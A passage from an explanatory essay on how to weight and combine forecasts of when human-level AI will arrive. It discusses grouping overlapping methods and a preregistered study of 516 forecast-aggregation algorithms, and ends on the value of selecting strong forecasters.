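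Equal weighting can still give too much weight to an approach that appears more than once among the methods. An expert who averages two versions of Cotra's model and one of Davidson's gives Cotra's approach two-thirds of the weight. It is better to group methods that share most of their inputs, weight the groups equally, and split each group's weight among its methods.

### 516 ways to combine forecasts

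Researchers have proposed many rules more sophisticated than the plain average. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, tested how well anyone can tell in advance which will work. In their preregistered study, 129 research teams submitted 516 algorithms for combining forecasts. The organisers ran these for six months on forecasts by 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports.

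The number of algorithms that significantly beat the plain mean and median varied by subject. The gains were largest in politics and climate, where algorithms that did well were also more likely to keep doing well than in economics and sports. The teams were overconfident about their own algorithms and other people's.

König-Kersting and colleagues then looked for features that would explain why some algorithms did better. They had expected several to matter, but no feature of an algorithm or its designers consistently did. The main exception was the use of past results, usually to measure each forecaster's earlier errors or to train a model, which was associated with greater accuracy in politics and climate. The lack of a consistent pattern conflicts with earlier studies in which particular ways of weighting forecasters improved accuracy.

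The algorithms combined different people's forecasts over months, so the study can't show which rule is best for combining several timelines from one person. It does weaken the case for a complex rule, because the only feature that predicted success requires a record of outcomes, and no such record exists for the date of human-level AI. Forecasts of nearer milestones could provide a record. An expert who writes down a forecast from each method for every benchmark question they answer would know, after a few dozen results, whether any method deserves more weight on questions of that kind.

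Who makes the forecasts may matter more than how the forecasts are combined. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the advantage of crowds of top forecasters over less select crowds was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls, two ways of pooling many people's forecasts.
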